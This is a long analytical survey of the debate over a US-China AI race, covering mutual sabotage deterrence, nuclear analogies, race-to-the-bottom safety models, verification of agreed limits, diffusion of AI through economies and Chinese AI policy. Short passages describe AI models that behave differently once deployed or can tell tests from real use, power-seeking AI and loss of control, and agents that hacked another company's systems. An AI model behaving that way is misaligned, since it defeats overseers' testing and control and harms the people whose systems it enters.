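In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. They add that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This explains well why a rival would want to attack, but if a few months are enough to win, the rival has at most a few months to discover the project, decide what to do and stop it.

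Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have been among the most persistent critics. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised doubts about the proposal's stability within about a week of its release. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later offered mutual restraint as an alternative to what he calls threats of preventive war. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a basic way, because a state promises to strike first at a country that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction it promises to hit back after an attack that everyone can see.

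That promise may be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The promise would then be least believable early on, when sabotage has the best chance of working, and by the time it became believable it might be too late.

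Hendrycks and Khoja answer that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, so it is better to adopt measures that make this temptation stabilising. They have a point, since ignoring the temptation would not remove it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright either. They think both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which raises it more.

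They also observe that MAIM works only if the governments concerned already believe in it. There is little sign that Washington does. In September 2026 Trump wrote "whoever wins AI, wins", which a leader would be unlikely to say if he expected to be attacked as his country neared victory. A defender of MAIM could say that no country has come close enough to superintelligence for the threat to matter. That may be true, but it would also mean that the deterrent is untested.

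### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and collects the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Scholars therefore tend to avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, although they accept that one could occur in military uses of AI. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and nobody knows how fast it will develop.

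These differences matter especially for deterrence. American and Soviet officials could count missiles and knew roughly what a warhead would do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted this way and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the technology keeps changing, so a balance may not last from one year to the next.

Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The same study contrasts the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only once the superpowers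 were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who takes the non-proliferation regime as his model for the deal the United States would offer after winning the race. If the study is right, that regime grew out of a standoff between two powers that could destroy each other. An offer from a country with a large lead would be more like the Baruch Plan.

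Another work in the review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord infers that even comparable secrecy around AI would leave rival teams close behind. The leader would then have very little time for safety work after its breakthrough before the next team caught up. Ord concludes that researchers should not put off safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready.

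RAND's more recent proposals draw on the Cold War differently. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough, or an attack on its own systems, has less reason to rush or to strike first. Mazarr's plan combines resilience with restraint and mutual assurance. A government can start building resilience on its own, which is a considerable advantage over any scheme that requires a rival's consent.

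But resilience and MAIM conflict. Frelinger and Mueller want AI systems that can withstand an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues need them to remain vulnerable. Resilience also protects a country only against limited advantages, so absorbing a first attack would not be enough if superintelligence let its owner overpower everyone else.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and colleagues think a country that races runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, it may provoke a war, and everyone may lose control of AI.

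They say least about the risk of being overtaken. At most one country can win a race, and it may not be the United States. They think China is not obviously racing now, so if Washington acts as though a race is already under way, it could push Beijing into one that the United States then loses. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will race whatever Washington does. Both sides think losing would be terrible, but they disagree about how much American choices affect Chinese ones.

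Rendall and colleagues give other reasons why an AI race could lead to war. Faster progress in military AI would shorten the time that leaders have to think in a crisis, and could tempt weaker nuclear states to let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Nobody can measure AI power well, so two governments could both expect to win a war, and one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces. Governments may also fear that AI will let an enemy find their submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make states quick to fire. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous.

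AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might help monitor arms control agreements and make fewer errors of judgement than frightened officials. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster development could improve stability by making it clear sooner what AI can do. This would help if uncertainty about AI's capabilities were the main cause of conflict, but much less if governments learned that AI gives the leading country a decisive advantage.

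Loss of control is the danger with no parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so a model may act differently once in use. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such surveys show that many experts are worried, but they are weak evidence of how likely power-seeking AI is.

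People who favour speed often say that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but racing also leaves less time to study them. If it doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrived. Many safety methods also assume that developers can stop. For example, a test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use to a company that will release the model anyway.

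Some of the necessary work is political, and better AI cannot speed it up much. Legislatures need time to debate and pass laws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention an agreement between China and the United States that would remove the loser's reason to start a preventive war. They think a race would make this work harder by encouraging secrecy and leaving less time for negotiation.

Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then pressure Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that an American government would care enough about safety to use the lead this way, but Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence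 under control. The testing scheme in Trump's June order does not really address this objection, since its classified tests measure what models can do in cyber operations rather than whether they follow their developers' intentions.

### The security dilemma and the choice to race

A security dilemma is hardest to escape when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI is a difficult case because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. Rendall and colleagues expect the possibility of a decisive advantage to make the dilemma intense. A government that speeds up because it fears falling behind gives its rival the same fear, and if the rival speeds up too, each has evidence that it was right to hurry.

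Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this choice as a simple game in which two countries each either race or hold back, and each country's payoff depends on what both do. They start with payoffs that fit the case for racing and change them as their argument proceeds.

| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates | After adding the gains from cooperation |
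|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the first column make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The final payoffs make the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each country then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races.

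The change matters because trust can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*p* under the final payoffs and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers should matter, so the exact threshold means little. But restraint can still be the better choice for a country that isn't certain its rival will hold back.

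Most of the argument depends on the last step. In the third column, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back then makes racing the safer choice. Restraint becomes attractive only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, mainly because of what cooperation could achieve. Yet they leave open how likely such cooperation is. A sceptic can therefore accept everything they say about the dangers of a race and still think the United States has to race.

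They do give reasons to expect more restraint than the sceptic expects. They point out that governments still invest relatively little in frontier AI, researchers move between countries, and many companies publish their models' weights, none of which they would expect in a real race. They also argue that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They leave open whether a country should race even against a rival that is certain to race, since human extinction may be much worse than the rival's victory.

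### How competition reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up to win. Their model has *n* teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

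A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a working AI, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by taking risks when *μ* is large.

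Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those victories now carry an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

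The teams have no reason to change their safety level *s* when the gain from doing so equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

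That last result depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
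| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a strong rival close behind has to cut corners as well. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare their models on public tests, so the other two columns are probably closer to the present.

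When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Amodei's point that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, but enmity matters just as much. If a country increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by measures that raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, its safety level stays at one third. Export controls could have this effect if they lengthened the American lead and worsened relations with China in the same proportion.

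The result also depends on who counts as a team. The race between the United States and China involves more than two competitors, because several companies compete within each country. An agreement between the governments would remove only part of the pressure unless each could also restrain its own companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the danger in most versions of their model.

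The paper acknowledges several simplifications. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams go straight to the final outcome without reacting to events along the way. The model also has a single finish line, and no team can steal a rival's work, sabotage it, start a war or sign an agreement. Safety always slows a team down, although in reality a reliable AI system may also be easier to sell. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for the United States and China. The model does establish that well-informed teams who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

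Later work has included some of the missing factors. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with features of commercial patent races. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in this model, but spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages teams to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### What agreed limits would need

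States could agree not to build AI above a certain level until people knew how to control it, which would be the strictest kind of limit. A milder agreement would not cap capability but would require safety tests and monitoring for dangerous abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support both ideas, depending on how great the risks turn out to be. Rendall and colleagues also discuss an international agency to regulate superintelligence and a single international project with a monopoly on advanced research, but warn that both face obstacles familiar from atomic energy.

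Aschenbrenner objects that a state could break any such agreement in secret and gain a permanent lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the rules would have to be enforced strongly, perhaps even against small violations, but they offer few concrete methods beyond severe economic sanctions. Verification looks more promising for now, because frontier training still takes large data centres that are relatively easy to monitor. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets there, however, so researchers are looking for methods that reveal little beyond whether a state is keeping its promises.

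Verification may also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not easily watch. An agreement based on large data centres would gain time but would have to change as the technology did. The same progress would weaken MAIM, because saboteurs would no longer have obvious targets.

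Sharing safety research requires less of governments. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think similar help with AI could succeed even if wider agreements failed. But Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding that found cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology needed a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety methods that require access to a company's best models would raise the same difficulty.

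Deterrence and agreed limits can also support each other. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Such a treaty could provide a clear definition of what is prohibited and inspectors to look for violations, both of which MAIM lacks. The threat of force would provide the enforcement that many proposals for cooperation leave vague. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might allow time for cooperation to produce better safeguards, but they warn that too much hostility would wreck that cooperation.

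## The case that adoption matters more than the best model

Most of the writers discussed so far, whether they want to race, deter or negotiate, assume that power goes to the country with the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have historically gained on their rivals by getting a major technology into use across their whole economies, even if it was invented elsewhere. His argument makes it less alarming that China and the United States may have similar models within months of each other, because the difference in power between the two countries would then come from how well their companies, schools and armed forces use those models.

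### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied past contests between great powers for lessons about AI, and that the evidence kept contradicting the standard explanation, leading-sector theory. According to this theory, a new technology creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that innovates first in them earns large profits before others can catch up. It then turns this wealth into wider economic and military power. A government that believes the theory will concentrate on winning a few industries and worry most about who makes the next breakthrough.

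Ding's alternative, which Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, reviewed for the International Monetary Fund, concerns general-purpose technologies. These keep improving, have uses in many industries, and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The argument goes as follows:

1. A general-purpose technology does little for productivity at first, because early versions are crude and businesses have organised themselves around older methods.
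2. Over several decades, companies in many industries redesign their machines, buildings and jobs to suit it.
3. The combined gains across these industries exceed the profits of the industry that makes the technology.
4. Some countries go through this faster than others, mainly because they train more ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular trade.
5. A country where the technology spreads faster also grows faster, and can eventually afford more military power.

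One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Leading-sector theory attributes this to Britain falling behind in new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. But Germany excelled in those industries. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes on the eve of the First World War, and foreign chemists envied its universities. If dominating new industries determined which economy led, Germany should have done at least as well as the United States, but American productivity pulled ahead.

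Ding's explanation is machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American armouries developed this way of making parts for guns in the first half of the nineteenth century, and other manufacturers then used it for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. All these products needed metal drilled, milled and ground in similar ways, so an improvement made for one industry soon helped the others.

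The timing also fits, because by 1900 machine tools had been spreading for more than half a century, while electricity had barely begun to change factories. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates electricity's breakthrough to Edison's lamp and first power station in 1879–82, and its first usable product to the Niagara transmission line of 1896. The United States did not lead the world in science in these years, and Ding instead credits its technical colleges, which trained many mechanical engineers, and the common standards that let their work spread between firms. Britain, by contrast, relied more on apprenticeship.

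Germany makes this case a good test of leading-sector theory but a weaker test of Ding's own, because the United States also had more land, more raw materials and a larger home market than its rivals, and would probably have grown quickly whichever theory is right. The book has only three main cases, and general-purpose technologies are easier to identify once their effects are known. The most recent case does support Ding, because Japan did not overtake the United States despite its success in chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s.

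The theory explains economic growth over decades, not who would win a war next year. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended it to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), arguing that electricity changed warfare in many ways, but slowly and with the help of a strong civilian industry. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War fits this argument better than it first appears, because the coalition had better weapons and sensors than Iraq, but its crews had also trained with them for years.

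### Why adoption is slow

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that draws on Ding's work. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, however fast the models improve.

The argument distinguishes four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and a better model mostly speeds up the early ones.

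The last stage can take decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around production lines. Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Prospect describes Narayanan and Kapoor's work on hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use. It also describes how unusual road situations have delayed self-driving cars.

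*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written five months later, adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

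These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the one on reasoning models also counts against the argument. Use of those models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, so the barrier was partly a badly designed menu, which a company can fix in a single release. Malpractice law and hospital routines will take longer to change. Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, notes that employment and pay are still rising for radiologists, who had seemed especially exposed to automation.

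Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, and they hardly discussed it because they believed obstacles outside the laboratory would limit its effects. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurred.

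In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes.

### How widely people use AI

By 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did, but very unevenly. More than half of working-age people use it in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Across American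 industries, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

Such surveys mostly count people who have used AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much it has changed their work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* describes AI's spread at work as fast but not unprecedented, and finds that companies lag behind their employees in adopting it, as they did with electricity and the personal computer. It cites Danish records that rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. It also cites research finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers.

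Both sides can use this evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that rapid uptake suggests weaker barriers than in the past, while the lack of any economy-wide effect suggests slow integration. It could also reflect the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganising before the gains appear. If so, figures from the next few years will be far more informative than today's.

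All these numbers describe civilian adoption, and armed forces could adopt AI faster or slower. A general can order a unit to use a new tool, which no economy-wide policy can do. But military software has to run on secure networks, and much military equipment stays in service for decades. The Trump administration's 2025 plan to list the tasks that the armed forces could automate suggests that the Pentagon was still at an early stage of adoption.

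### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies have won users abroad largely by publishing their models' weights. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*). By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). *Two Loops* describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

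The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) reports that American companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase also use Chinese models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* estimates that customers get about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Diadko (2026), in *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race*, puts the cost difference at up to a hundredfold, but this is the most favourable comparison and a poor guide to what a typical customer saves.

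American companies' prices are better evidence of the pressure on them. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, August 2026) reported that OpenAI would cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% and another by 20%. Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5. Developers also cut prices as their costs fall, so Chinese competition probably explains only part of these decisions.

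In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) argues that the United States has staked its leadership in AI on frontier models, which could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The danger is largely financial, because American companies will spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power, and they need high revenues to justify it. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, describes China as reducing the profit margins on expensive models with ones that are cheap enough and good enough for mass use. If most customers settle for those, American companies will have less money to build the next frontier model, and may lose the technical lead as well.

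The bet would still succeed if enough customers need the best model available. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do has reason to pay extra for it, but a cheaper model is enough for a shop that wants help answering emails. Nobody yet knows how the market will divide between these two kinds of customer.

It is also unclear how much power China gains from foreign downloads. When Airbnb runs a Chinese model, an American company becomes more productive, and on Ding's theory the United States benefits. Beijing also cannot easily cut off a model that Airbnb has already copied to its own computers. China does gain influence over technical standards, a community of developers who improve its models for free, and perhaps goodwill abroad, but these advantages are much smaller than the ones Ding has in mind when he writes about the rise of great powers. A download shows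 only that somebody copied a file, so download counts are an even weaker measure of diffusion than the chatbot figures that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

China's use of AI at home matters more to Ding's argument, but people who think adoption is decisive disagree about who is ahead. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that China is seeking dominance through wide use of its systems, having recognised that the strongest model may not decide the contest. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, sees China deploying AI widely while still pursuing the frontier. Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. The *International AI Safety Report* gives him some support, since it finds that most countries with high adoption are in Europe and North America. China has a strategy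 for promoting adoption, but the evidence that it has overtaken the United States in using AI is thin.

Supporters of this view recommend different policies from those who want to widen the lead. Ding's theory favours broad technical training, which would help no matter which model people use. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want stronger American support for open models and recalibrated export controls. Hsu, in *China’s AI has winning formula*, opposes banning Chinese models and wants America and its allies to release their own at scale. Releasing them would win users, but China could then study and run the published weights, which conflicts with the policy of protecting American models from copying.

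### When a few people are enough

Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install, but AI might one day do much of that work itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, citing Aschenbrenner, describes how a sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own use, while competition pushed everyone to adopt it quickly. In that case, the forty years spent rebuilding factories would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

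Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do the research this would require. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but when they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They tested the models of mid-2026 and plan to repeat the test as models improve. They also note that faster research would leave many delays in place. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed the rules.

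This answer works well for hospitals but much less well for the race between laboratories. Automated AI research only has to spread through a handful of companies to matter. Those companies' staff already use AI heavily, and the companies can reorganise their work without anyone's permission. A leading developer could pull further ahead this way while the rest of the country barely changed. It would still need power stations, chips and customers, but Ding's history gives little reason to think progress inside the laboratory would be slow.

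Cyberattacks are a problem for the theory even with today's models. A small team with one capable model can break into a foreign network even if neither country has adopted AI. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems, which *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) gives as one source of public anxiety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. That is true of cyberattacks, but a single intelligence agency can deploy a model in days.

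Adoption matters most in cyber defence. An attacker needs to find only one useful flaw, while defenders have to fix it on every machine that has it, including those in small hospitals and local utilities. The best model can shorten the search for flaws, but fixing them depends on whether thousands of organisations have the staff to update their software and do so regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which addresses this problem directly and is worth building whether China is three months or two years behind.

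## How China's government sees the contest

China's main national policy on AI is about adoption, which Jeffrey Ding considers decisive. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, which told every ministry and province to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The programme, known as AI Plus, ranges from crop breeding to elder care. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to pass a "penetration rate" of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI-equipped phones and connected cars count as smart devices, so China could get a long way towards these targets without changing much about how people work.

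The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, sets priorities until 2030 and largely builds on AI Plus. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the old plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one aims first to secure chips, computing power, software and data, and then to raise productivity across industries. The head of China's economic planning agency expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

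Readers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", but MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) points to a pledge of "extraordinary measures" and reports that many researchers noticed a new confidence. Chorzempa thinks the plan closely resembles Trump's AI Action Plan. Both governments want to speed up AI and describe it as crucial to strategic competition, though Beijing gives the state a much larger role. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, doubts that enthusiasm on this scale guarantees success.

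### Development and security

Chinese leaders usually mention AI's development and security together. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, means protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, as the translators of AI Plus explain. An official who promises *anquan* may therefore mean a model that makes fewer mistakes, a network that hackers cannot enter, or a country without political unrest. AI Plus covers all three. The State Council wants less opaque and less biased models, but it also wants to use AI for policing and for "maintaining and shaping national security".

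In practice, development tends to come first. In the DigiChina collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let companies experiment and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. Zhang credits this tolerance with helping China's internet companies grow, but notes that sudden crackdowns have frightened investors. The approach suits deepfakes, whose harm is public and gradual, but it would be a poor way to deal with an AI system that escaped human control, because officials might have no chance to step in afterwards.

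China's security officials worry most about the political danger of AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, for example by spreading rumours with fake audio and video. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Chen also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as models that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. American officials reason similarly about Chinese models, but they are preparing for an ability China may soon have, while Chen was talking about models that American companies had already built.

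### Export controls as containment

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese President Xi Jinping (2026) urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He named no country, but Zhou (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a commentary on the global state of AI, that Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security and has abandoned its old hands-off policy. One of his examples is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talks with leading AI companies about placing roughly 5% of their shares in a vehicle that the government would choose.

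In securitisation terms, Xi rejects the American claim that AI is a security emergency, but his security minister makes a similar claim at home. American officials are no more consistent, since they promote free trade in American AI but restrict chip exports.

Yang Jianlei writes frankly about what the restrictions have meant for China in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Communist Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao. Yang admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software tools. He also thinks Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at having their own. But he argues that an "external blockade", together with huge demand from Chinese industry, could push China to stop copying the West's habit of relying on ever more chips and electricity. This presents a constraint as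 an advantage, though he is right that China has plenty of electricity and more factories for testing new ideas than any other country.

The five-year plan turns this argument into policy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that officials wrote the previous plan before the sweeping American controls, and that the new one concentrates on breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies at home. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national computing network that will send work to data centres with idle chips. Chinese organisations waste a lot of computing capacity because they use shared cloud services far less than American ones do and run many small data centres of their own. Schaefer expects a more efficient system to help China whatever happens in the dispute over chips, so the Chinese government would have little reason to drop the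 effort if the United States relaxed its controls.

Beijing is also pressing its AI companies to give up American hardware, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Much of the pressure is financial. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the DigiChina collection that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts had in effect come to require it. Sun stresses that the state makes domestic chips cheaper and foreign ones riskier, rather than ordering companies to adopt particular chips.

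Beijing may also see people as an asset to protect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Such advice is an ordinary precaution between rival powers and falls short of a ban, but it suggests that officials had begun to see leading AI staff as holders of valuable secrets.

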